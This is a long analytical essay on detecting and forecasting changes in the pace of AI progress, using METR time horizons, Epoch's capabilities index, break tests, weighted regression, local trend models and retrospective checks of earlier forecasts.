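The ECI and time horizons agree about 2024, but their agreement is weak evidence if the same fault affects both. Both measure many of the same models, mostly on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Both also use assumed curves to convert success rates into a scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, so time horizons add much less information than an independent measure would.

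One possible shared fault is that developers train for well-known benchmarks. In that paper, Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and once from benchmarks they had not. The first estimate was 0.12 units higher on the paper's scale, or less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This is reassuring about narrow training for particular tests, but it doesn't rule out broader training on the kinds of problems that benchmarks tend to contain.

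A measure that doesn't use benchmarks would help more. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Combined revenue can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another, which starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, grows 10-fold every year, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

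The 2024 acceleration is therefore well supported for tasks with checkable answers. For other work there is little evidence either way.

### Watching for a break as it happens

Rerunning a break test after every release creates another version of the search problem. If the pace hasn't changed, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% after ten tests on steadily accumulating data and about 25% after twenty, and a forecaster who keeps testing will eventually report an acceleration that hasn't happened.

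*Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, Stinchcombe and White, 1996) describes a test that keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm at a fixed level, however long the monitoring lasts. The test raises the threshold for declaring a change as data accumulate.

A simplified version works like this. For each new model, the forecaster divides its distance from the old trend by the typical scatter, and adds the result to a running total $Q_n$. After $n$ models, the alarm sounds if

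$$|Q_n|>\sqrt{(n+4)\left(6+\ln\frac{n+4}{4}\right)}$$

The 6 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at about 5%. The 4 is adjustable. Smaller values make the alarm more sensitive to early changes and less sensitive to later ones.

The price of fewer false alarms is delay. Suppose METR measures one frontier model a month, the old trend is known exactly, and the doubling time suddenly falls from six months to three. On average, the running total would cross each threshold after this many months:

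| Typical error in a log horizon | Repeated 5% tests | Chu-style threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 months | 7 months |
| 0.6 | 7 months | 10 months |
| Chance of a false alarm in 20 months without a change | about 25% | at most about 5% |

In practice detection would take longer, because the old trend is uncertain and METR measures frontier models less regularly than this.

#### Simulated accelerations

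Ho and colleagues ran a fuller test of how soon the ECI's method could detect a doubling of pace. They simulated models with known capabilities that rise steadily and then, in the main example, twice as fast from the start of 2027. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks, estimated capabilities from those scores alone, and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

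When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the standard level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

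However, the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on noise and the length of the data. A single detection is therefore weak evidence that the pace has changed. If the prior probability of a doubling in pace is 10%, and the method always detects a real doubling, a detection raises that probability to only about 23% at the 38% false positive rate.

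The simulated data were also favorable to the method. The main example has about 60 new models a year, spread evenly over time, with no extra noise for the newest ones. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to identify possible accelerations for further study, and suggest that more formal sequential tests might work better.

On real data up to late 2025, the same method found a change in slope in April 2024, after which capability grew 1.95 times as fast. This acceleration was well supported, but it would not have triggered the alarm, which was set for a doubling of the growth rate.

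### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the most important recent test for a change of pace, METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which METR used, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic measures a change in pace by fitting a line in two pieces and dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

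METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 applies to one version of the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

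#### One jump or a faster trend

Three unreleased models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026.

That increase is small compared with the interval. These models are more useful for distinguishing a lasting change of pace from a single jump in April, when Mythos arrived. A slope ratio alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose capability had been rising by 15 points a year, jumped by 7.5 points halfway through the latest year, and then continued at its old pace. An ordinary least-squares line fitted to models released at even intervals during that year would rise at about 26 points a year, or 1.75 times the old rate.

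The models released after the jump would show the difference. These are the distances above the old trend in three invented cases that all agree in April:

| | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in April, then the old pace | 7.5 points | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| The same jump, then 1.6 times the old pace | 7.5 | 9.8 | 12 |
| Pace doubled in October 2025, no jump | 7.5 | 11.3 | 15 |

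With errors of two or three points, a few models from the summer and autumn could rule out the first case but could not reliably separate the second from the third. The public argument is roughly at this point, with thezvi rejecting a pure jump because of the internal scores and dprkay favoring a jump followed by a smaller acceleration.

Developers usually finish training a model some time before they release it. If a chart dates public models by their release but the newest, internal models by the end of training, the internal models appear too early and the trend looks too steep. When scores rise by 28 points a year, dating a model two months too early has the same effect as adding almost five points to its score.

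#### An outside check

Outsiders can make a similar comparison with Epoch AI's public scores. Seven Claude models set a new high for Anthropic between February 2024 and September 2025, and their scores rose by 13.2 points a year. Another five did so between November 2025 and June 2026, with scores rising by 18.5 points a year. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, but with so few models, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 2.1, which includes both METR's estimate and no change.

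Some of that extra growth may come from catching up. At the end of September 2025, Anthropic's best public model was about three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. Closing a three-point gap in a little over eight months adds more than four points a year to a company's growth, even if the frontier advances no faster than before.

There is less sign that the pace has doubled across the frontier as a whole. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, and the straight line through earlier reasoning models reaches 165.8 at that date. The score comes from a later calculation than the line, so the match could be off by a point or so. If the whole industry's pace had doubled in October 2025, the record would have been near 180. We can't tell from public models whether the best internal models, which METR had access to, have moved further ahead.

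METR has acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow during its baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. If the normal pace was a quarter faster than the one METR used, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. The public data only weakly support this concern, because almost all of the baseline period falls on the faster side of the break in trend that Epoch AI found.

#### What Anthropic redacted

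Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and which conclusions depended on them. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster and make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods, but it applies less clearly to the dates and scores of old models, which would be enough for outsiders to repeat the break tests.

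There are some reasons to trust METR's conclusion anyway. It took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny, and had about two and a half full-time people on the project. thezvi reports that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Forecasters who accept METR's figure rely on its judgment more than on evidence they can examine, so they should use a wider range than the published interval.

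### Why a date is not a cause

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research and development, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But in a summary quoted by thezvi, METR also says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the measured acceleration begins. Inferring the cause from the timing alone would therefore give a wrong or incomplete explanation.

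The evidence that the pace has accelerated is stronger than the direct evidence about why. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them. Faster researchers also don't speed up the company by the same factor if their work has to wait for computing power or someone else's decision.

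The cause of the 2024 break is also hard to identify. Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes within a few months. They trained models to reason at length before answering, used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), and devoted more computing power to each answer. Any combination of these changes could have produced the same break on the same date.

What happens next depends on the cause of the change in pace. A new training method may raise capability once and then leave growth at its old rate. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, growth may keep accelerating until something limits it. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

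## Producing a forecast that allows for doubtful data

Forecasters often have to decide how much weight to give the newest result before anyone knows whether it is an error, a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. Ordinary regression gives every model equal weight, even when METR could barely measure the latest one.

### Weighting models by their uncertainty

Weighted regression lets uncertain models pull less on the line. The usual weight for model $i$ is

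$$w_i=\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2+\tau^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the measurement error for that model, and $\tau$ is the spread of true capabilities around the trend. Both are in doublings if the line is fitted to the base-2 logarithm of the horizon.

The standard error $\sigma_i$ can be calculated from the published 95% interval, which spans 3.92 standard errors. For o3, the interval of 74 to 201 minutes implies an error of 0.37 doublings. According to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new benchmark*, METR first announced a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, which implies an error of 1.03 doublings. These errors are slightly too small because they leave out uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including it widens the intervals by 14%, which raises the variances by about 30%.

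Nobody publishes $\tau$, but a forecaster can estimate it from the residuals. The seven models for which METR listed both a TH1 and a TH1.1 horizon in January scatter around their TH1.1 trend line by about 0.6 doublings. Squaring that gives 0.36, and subtracting the average measurement variance of 0.24 leaves 0.12, so $\tau$ is about 0.35. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and 0.4 is a reasonable round figure.

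The weights need to include $\tau$ as well as measurement error, because even a perfectly measured model can be unusually large or small for its date. Suppose one developer discloses its training compute to within 1%, while analysts know the other models' compute only to within a factor of three. Weighting by measurement error alone would give the disclosed model about 12,000 times the weight of any other, and the fitted line would pass almost exactly through it. If training runs typically scatter around the trend by a factor of two, the correct weight is only about 3.5 times that of the others. With two disclosed models, weighting by measurement error alone would make the estimated growth rate depend almost entirely on those two, and its reported standard error would be far too small.

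For time horizons the second term matters less, because every model has a large measurement error. The main effect of weighting is to reduce the pull of Opus 4.6. These are forecasts for the end of 2026, from lines fitted to the TH1.1 horizons of those seven models, before and after adding Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours:

| Method | Without Opus 4.6 | With Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 37 hours | 50 hours |
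| Weighted by measurement error only | 37 hours | 40 hours |
| Weighted by measurement error and scatter | 37 hours | 41 hours |
| Huber regression | 34 hours | 50 hours |
| Theil–Sen | 57 hours | 67 hours |

### Why robust methods help less than expected

The last two rows use robust methods, which are meant to resist outliers. Huber regression treats points near the line as least squares does, but beyond a cutoff it weights them in inverse proportion to their distance from the line. Theil–Sen calculates the slope between every pair of points and takes the median.

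Huber regression gave Opus 4.6 full weight because the new point pulled the line towards itself, leaving a residual of 0.74 doublings, below the cutoff of 0.85. The forecast rose by more than it did with least squares. Before Opus 4.6 was added, Huber regression had treated the November 2023 version of GPT-4 as an outlier and roughly halved its weight. Opus 4.6 increased the overall scatter, so the GPT-4 point no longer counted as an outlier.

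Theil–Sen moved less but started much higher. It gave almost no weight to the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is 1.8 doublings above its line, so its doubling time was 117 days instead of 138. In a long series, Theil–Sen resists a single final point that is very wrong. But the error in a bad time horizon is rarely large compared with the usual scatter, and when METR runs short of long tasks, several of the newest models may share the same error. A robust slope also doesn't protect a forecaster who extends it from the latest measurement.

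The same resistance makes these methods slow to reflect a real change. Suppose twelve quarterly models follow a trend exactly, and then the pace doubles. The Theil–Sen slope doesn't change for the next four models, because more than half of all pairs of models still come from the old trend. The least-squares slope does rise over those four models, but only by 19%.

Robust methods are therefore better suited to cleaning up the early part of a series than to judging its latest points. For the newest models, weights based on known measurement errors are safer because they don't depend on whether a result is surprising.

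### Letting the pace change gradually

A straight line assumes one pace for the whole period. A local linear trend model lets the pace drift:

$$y_t=\mu_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\beta_{t-1},\qquad \beta_t=\beta_{t-1}+\zeta_t$$

The measurement $y_t$ is the true level $\mu_t$ plus noise $\varepsilon_t$. Each period, the level rises by the current pace $\beta$, and the pace changes by a random amount $\zeta_t$. Some versions also add random jumps to the level. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, describes the wider family of state space models, in which the observations reflect a hidden state that changes over time.

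The forecaster keeps a running estimate of the level, $m$, and of the pace, $b$. When a new measurement arrives, the surprise is its distance from what those estimates predicted, and both estimates move by a share of it:

$$e_t=y_t-(m_{t-1}+b_{t-1})$$

$$m_t=m_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+K_1e_t,\qquad b_t=b_{t-1}+K_2e_t$$

The two shares depend on one number, $q=\sigma_\zeta^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the variance of changes in pace divided by the variance of the noise. In a long series they settle at values that satisfy

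$$K_2=\frac{K_1^2}{2-K_1},\qquad q=\frac{K_2^2}{1-K_1}$$

The table shows what happens when a quarterly series with a doubling time of 131 days produces a result one doubling above the forecast.

| $q$ | Share added to the level, $K_1$ | Share added to the quarterly pace, $K_2$ | New doubling time | One-year forecast multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 126 days | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 118 days | 1.6 |
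| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 101 days | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 78 days | 6.5 |

The model is an ordinary straight line when $q$ is zero, and it follows every new result closely when $q$ is 1. If the noise is 0.6 doublings, a $q$ of 0.01 means that the pace typically changes by about 0.06 doublings, or 9% of its value, from one quarter to the next, which seems plausible for AI. A $q$ of 1 would mean a typical change almost as large as the pace itself.

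Software can estimate $q$ from the data, but in a short series the estimate is often exactly zero even when the pace drifts. It is better to choose two or three plausible values and show the forecast for each.

The forecasting model can also use a different noise variance for each measurement. With $q$ at 0.01, an AI model whose measurement error is twice the usual size moves the estimated level and pace only about a third as much as one with the usual error. This combines the advantages of weighting with those of a changing trend. The drawback is some delay in following a sudden break, because the forecasting model is built for gradual changes in pace.

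### How much old data to keep

Even if a forecaster is sure that the pace changed on a certain date, keeping some of the earlier data can be better than using only the data since then, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. The older data bias the estimate towards the old pace, but they also make it less noisy.

Suppose the pace rose from 0.6 to 0.9 doublings a quarter a year ago, and each quarter's measured growth has an independent error of 0.6. An average of the four quarters since the break has no bias and a typical error of 0.30. Adding the four quarters before the break biases the average by 0.15 but lowers the typical error to 0.26. If the pace had instead doubled to 1.2, adding those quarters would raise the typical error to 0.37. Data from before the break therefore help when the break is small, the measurements are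 noisy and the break is recent. The last two conditions usually hold for AI.

Nobody knows the size or date of the break exactly, so the forecaster can't calculate the best window. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed either choosing the window that would have forecast past data best or averaging the forecasts from several windows. Most AI series are too short for the first method, which leaves averaging.

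METR fits three TH1.1 trends, to data starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024. If each is extended from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes to the end of 2026, the geometric mean of the three forecasts is 49 hours. This average still favors recent data, because models released since 2024 are included in all three trends and those from before 2023 in only one.

A good reason to prefer one window can justify giving the windows unequal weights. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* made the case for the trend since 2024, but its author expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' spending on compute. On that view, the shortest window best describes the recent past but is a poor guide for forecasting beyond the slowdown. Without a reason like this, equal weights are hard to beat, because estimating better ones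 takes more past forecasts than AI researchers have.

Forecasters can also average across models, such as a straight line, a local trend and a curve that steepens. They should combine the models' whole forecast ranges, not just their central values, because the disagreement between models is part of the uncertainty.

Ignoring a break makes a forecast overconfident as well as inaccurate. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) tested this on data made up of shares of a total. One month ahead, forecast intervals from a model that included the transition contained the outcome 79.6% of the time, compared with 53.6% for a baseline without the break. Six months ahead, the figures were 75.0% and 43.8%, based on only eight forecasts. At three and six months, a simpler model with a fixed effect for the break gave better central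 forecasts than the transition model on the main measure of distance, but its intervals were still too narrow.

### What economists did with the pandemic

Economic forecasters faced an extreme version of the problem in 2020, when US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to nearly 15% in April. Many used vector autoregressions, which predict each of several series from the past values of all of them, and a few such extreme months could dominate the estimates of every coefficient.

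*How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022) keeps the pandemic data but lets the size of the shocks rise temporarily. Its model estimates a separate volatility multiplier for each of March, April and May 2020, after which volatility decays towards normal at an estimated rate. Months with large multipliers get little weight when the coefficients are estimated, just as the Opus 4.6 data point does in a weighted regression.

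In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) used a simpler method, excluding the crisis months when they estimated an existing model of eleven monthly and quarterly series. The model's forecasts for the second quarter of 2020 were poor, but later ones were about as good as the median forecast from a survey of professional forecasters.

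Lenza and Primiceri agreed that dropping the extreme months could be acceptable for estimating the coefficients, but they objected to the resulting forecast range. Fitting a model without the pandemic data amounts to assuming that future shocks will be of the usual size, so the forecasts vastly underestimated the uncertainty while volatility was still high. Their own model produced wider ranges because they modeled the high volatility as fading gradually.

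Both lessons apply to AI. Dropping a doubtful time horizon and refitting the trend is a reasonable check on the slope, but the forecast range should still allow for whatever made that horizon doubtful. If METR's task suite is too easy for Opus 4.6, it will probably be too easy for the next record-setting model, and the next measurement will have at least as large an error.

The comparison is imperfect because economists knew what had caused the strange figures and when it had started, and they had good reason to think the shock was temporary. They also had decades of monthly data, so losing a few months made little difference. An AI forecaster who drops one model may lose an eighth of the data, as well as the best evidence of a change in pace. Nobody doubted that unemployment had really risen, whereas the 14.5-hour horizon might have been wrong.

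### A forecast from late February 2026

Suppose it is 25 February 2026, five days after METR published the 14.5-hour result, and the question is the longest 50% time horizon among public models at the end of the year. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 402 days before that date and Opus 4.6 329 days before it. Extending METR's three trends from each model gives

| Doubling time | From Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes | From Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours |
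|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 22 hours | 46 hours |
| 131 days | 45 hours | 83 hours |
| 89 days | 120 hours | 190 hours |

Opus 4.5 is a sensible starting point because it was close to the trend. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released 17 days later, was also close to it. Metavert lists GPT-5.2 at about 5.9 hours, and a 131-day doubling time starting from Opus 4.5 predicts 5.8 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6 changes the forecast most if the trend is slow, because a faster trend would have predicted a higher score for Opus 4.6.

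The six forecasts range from 22 to 190 hours, and a forecaster needs to say how likely they are. The next step is to turn the three readings of the surprising result into cases:

- *Old pace.* The doubling time is still 131 days, and the 14.5-hour reading was too high. Opus 4.6 should have scored about 7.8 hours, and the forecast is 45 hours.
- *One-off jump.* The reading is right, but growth continues at the old pace. The forecast is 83 hours.
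- *Faster trend.* The doubling time is 89 days. Opus 4.6 should have scored about 9.4 hours, so the reading was still somewhat high, and the forecast is 120 hours.

Each case needs a probability that doesn't take the new reading into account. These are judgments, and other people could reasonably choose different numbers. The faster trend gets 30%, because METR's data since 2024 supported it but came from few models. A jump of this size gets 10%, because none of the five 2025 models in the regressions above was more than about 25% above the trend line. The old pace gets the remaining 60%.

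Bayes' rule then multiplies each probability by how well the case predicted the reading:

$$P(\text{case}\mid\text{reading})\;\propto\;P(\text{case})\times e^{-d^2/2s^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance in doublings between the reading and the case's prediction, and $s$ is the typical distance when the case is true. METR's interval implied an error of about one doubling, but part of that error comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models. Taking 0.7 doublings for the part specific to Opus 4.6 and 0.4 for true scatter gives an $s$ of about 0.8.

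| Case | Starting probability | Relative likelihood of 14.5 hours | Updated probability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 60% | 0.54 | 50% | 45 hours |
| One-off jump | 10% | 1.00 | 15% | 83 hours |
| Faster trend | 30% | 0.74 | 35% | 120 hours |

The jump hypothesis has the highest likelihood partly because the size of the jump was chosen to match the reading, which is another reason to give it a low prior probability.

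Every case also needs a range. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day doubling time. That uncertainty alone produces a range of 30 to 72 hours in the old-pace case, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.3 doublings. Error in the starting point adds 0.4, the scatter of future record holders adds 0.4, and error in measuring them adds 0.7. Independent errors add as squares, so the total is about one doubling. The resulting range for the old-pace case includes the 22 hours that the 196-day trend predicts.

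Combining the three cases gives a median of about 70 hours, with an 80% range of 24 to 205 hours, a 74% chance of passing a 40-hour work week, and a 15% chance of passing a 167-hour work month. With the starting probabilities, the same three forecasts would have had a median of 63 hours, so Opus 4.6's score raises the median by only about a tenth, even though it was more than twice the previous record.

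That restraint is hard to keep up when a result looks dramatic. The same month, METR's Cotra wrote that her January software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

The exact probabilities matter less than one might expect. Someone who gave the faster trend a 60% probability and the old pace 25% after seeing the reading would have a median of about 90 hours, well inside the original range. A forecaster who simply extended the shortest trend from the newest reading would have said 190 hours, close to the top of that range.

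### Updating when the next result arrives

METR's March correction then lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 to 12 hours. This figure should replace the old one, because treating it as a second measurement would count the same test twice. Repeating the calculation gives probabilities of 55% for the old pace, 12% for a jump and 33% for a faster trend. The forecast assuming a jump falls to 68 hours because it starts from a lower level, and the overall median falls to 64 hours.

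Suppose a developer releases another leading model in early April. The old pace predicts a horizon of about 11 hours, the jump predicts about 17, and the faster trend predicts about 15. The next table shows how different readings would change the probabilities, with the three end-of-year forecasts held fixed.

| Reading for the April model | Old pace | One-off jump | Faster trend | Median forecast |
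|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 55% | 12% | 33% | 64 hours |
| 8 hours | 68% | 7% | 25% | 58 hours |
| 16 hours | 49% | 14% | 37% | 68 hours |
| 32 hours | 30% | 22% | 48% | 80 hours |
| "At least 16 hours" | 38% | 18% | 44% | 75 hours |

The last row matches what METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview in May. The likelihood in that row is the chance of any reading above 16 hours, which is 24% in the old-pace case and about 50% in the other two. This makes the old pace less likely, but still plausible.

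Even this update is probably too large, because the calculation treats the errors for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as independent. If METR's shortage of long tasks inflated both readings, the second adds less evidence than the table implies. A full calculation would also adjust the level within each case, as the local trend model does.

The readings do little to distinguish a jump from a faster trend. By 1 October, a jump would imply about 42 hours and a faster trend about 60, a difference still smaller than the typical error in one reading. A forecaster would need several models from the second half of the year, or better measurements, to choose between them.

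### Stating the forecast

A forecast is much easier to check and revise if it comes with its data and assumptions. This is the February forecast in a form that others could reuse:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Longest 50% time horizon that METR reports for a public model released by 31 December 2026 |
| Forecast | Median 70 hours; 80% range 24 to 205 hours |
| Date of forecast | 25 February 2026 |
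| Forecast origin | 5 February 2026, the release date of Opus 4.6 |
| Vintage | METR's TH1.1 data as of 20 February 2026 |
| Method | Three cases, each with a standard error of one doubling |
| Probabilities | Old pace 50%, one-off jump 15%, faster trend 35% |
| Median before counting the newest result | 63 hours |
| Scored against | METR's first published figure, on whatever suite it uses at the time |
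| If METR gives only a lower bound | Score only the thresholds that the bound settles |
| What would lower it | A downward correction to Opus 4.6, or a new leading model below about 10 hours in April |
| What would raise it | Several new models well above the 131-day trend, especially on a suite with longer tasks |
| Next update | When METR revises its data or adds a record holder |

The row for lower bounds matters because METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could not have confirmed a 70-hour horizon. A report of "at least 40 hours" would show that models had passed a work week, but not whether they had passed a work month.

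The date and vintage also stop a forecaster from quietly improving an old forecast after the data are revised. When METR corrected its estimate for Opus 4.6 in March, the right step was to publish a new version of the forecast with a median of 64 hours and keep the original for scoring.

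## How earlier forecasts from fresh data turned out

The February 2026 example gave only a little weight to a dramatic new result. Since 2018, several real forecasters have also had to decide how much weight to give such a result, and enough time has passed to check most of their predictions.

### The compute trend of 2018

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, or roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI first published a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), and later gave it as 3.4 months.

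The estimate used 15 systems. The first was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the newest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three, which was enough for a range this large. If AlphaGo Zero had used a third of the estimated compute, the doubling time between it and AlexNet would have been 3.7 months instead of 3.4.

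OpenAI made no numerical forecast, but it thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop, and saw how growth could continue for several more years. Others did extrapolate the trend, and as late as 2022, Lohn and Musser used the 3.4-month doubling time to project training costs.

By then, the largest training runs had nearly stopped growing for a while. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) cite Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 550-fold in the 31 months between them.

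Checking the cost would have raised doubts at the time. OpenAI believed the largest runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars. Starting from $5 million, 550-fold growth would mean nearly $3 billion of hardware for one run by spring 2020, before accounting for any fall in chip prices. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued within two months that the trend would quickly become unaffordable.

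Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone models and fitted separate trends to the periods before and after AlphaZero. They grouped models with exceptionally high compute for their date as "large-scale".

| Models | Doubling time up to AlphaZero, December 2017 | Doubling time from then to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months (31 models) | 4.5 months (62 models) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months (24) | 4.2 months (47) |
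| Large-scale, from 2015 | 3.0 months (7) | 8.7 months (15) |

OpenAI's estimate was therefore about right for the period it covered. A straight line fitted the seven early large-scale models better than any other group, explaining 95% of the variation, but their growth rate later changed the most. The close fit to those seven models was not evidence that the trend would continue.

Sevilla and colleagues think the large-scale models formed a separate trend that began when companies became willing to spend far more on flagship projects. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. They are not confident in the division, because they first picked the large-scale models by eye and then chose a threshold to match.

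AlphaGo Zero steepened the earlier trend line, where it was the last point, and flattened the next one, where it was an early point. It also kept later models off the list of records. When Sevilla and colleagues excluded AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, AlphaGo Master, the number of record-setting models after 2015 rose from seven to nine and their growth looked faster.

The slowdown also misled people. Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. But Epoch AI currently estimates that frontier training compute has doubled about every five months since 2020. Sevilla and colleagues reported a ten-month doubling time for large-scale models, which is also slower than Epoch's estimate, though the two series use different definitions. Sevilla and colleagues had also warned that the slowdown might be noise.

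### Two growth rates from METR

METR's March 2025 paper gave forecasters two doubling times to choose from, a headline estimate of seven months and a less robust estimate of three months based on only six models released in 2024.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the paper's newest model, had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At the headline rate, with horizons doubling every seven months, the forecast for nineteen months later was 6.5 hours. At the fragile rate, with horizons doubling every three months, it was 79 hours. The November 2026 update put GPT-6 Astra, a model from that September, at about 40 hours, so the first forecast was too low by a factor of six and the second was too high by a factor of two.

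METR changed its tasks twice in between, so this is an imperfect test, but those changes alone are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. The paper's caution about six data points was still reasonable. Taking the geometric mean of the two forecasts would have given 23 hours.

### Greenblatt on GPT-5

In August 2025, GPT-5's result seemed to support the slower rate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by then, but METR measured GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours.

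His estimates of the doubling time ranged from 135 days for 2025 so far to about 210 days historically. He suspected that o3 had caused a one-time bump in 2025 and forecast 170 days for the next two years, about midway between the two estimates. He also cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. When a commenter asked whether he was reading too much into one model, he replied on the Redwood Research blog that GPT-5 had prompted him to write up his views but was not the main reason they had changed.

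Extrapolating from GPT-5's original time horizon of 138 minutes with a 170-day doubling time gives 12 hours by September 2026, less than a third of what METR reported. Part of the shortfall comes from a data revision in January, when METR raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes. Starting from 214 minutes gives 19 hours with the 170-day doubling time and about 29 with the 135-day one.

Greenblatt later reversed his update. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a just under 30% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, slightly above his original estimate, though he calls such guesses unstable. He still underestimated the speedup in 2026. According to thezvi, he had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times, while METR estimated 1.9 times for Anthropic.

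### Cotra's forecast and retraction

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra forecast on 14 January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th percentile was around 40 hours. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5.

Cotra later explained that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. This adjustment gave the recent rate little weight. Her median required a doubling every 173 days, and her 80th percentile required one every 132 days. Within weeks, METR published TH1.1, which gave a central estimate of 131 days for the doubling time of models since 2023.

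On the same day she forecast an ECI record of 169, this time staying close to the recent trend. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, and Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 170 at the new year, so this forecast looks good, allowing for small changes in the scale. Her two forecasts covered mostly the same models, and the one that followed the recent trend did better.

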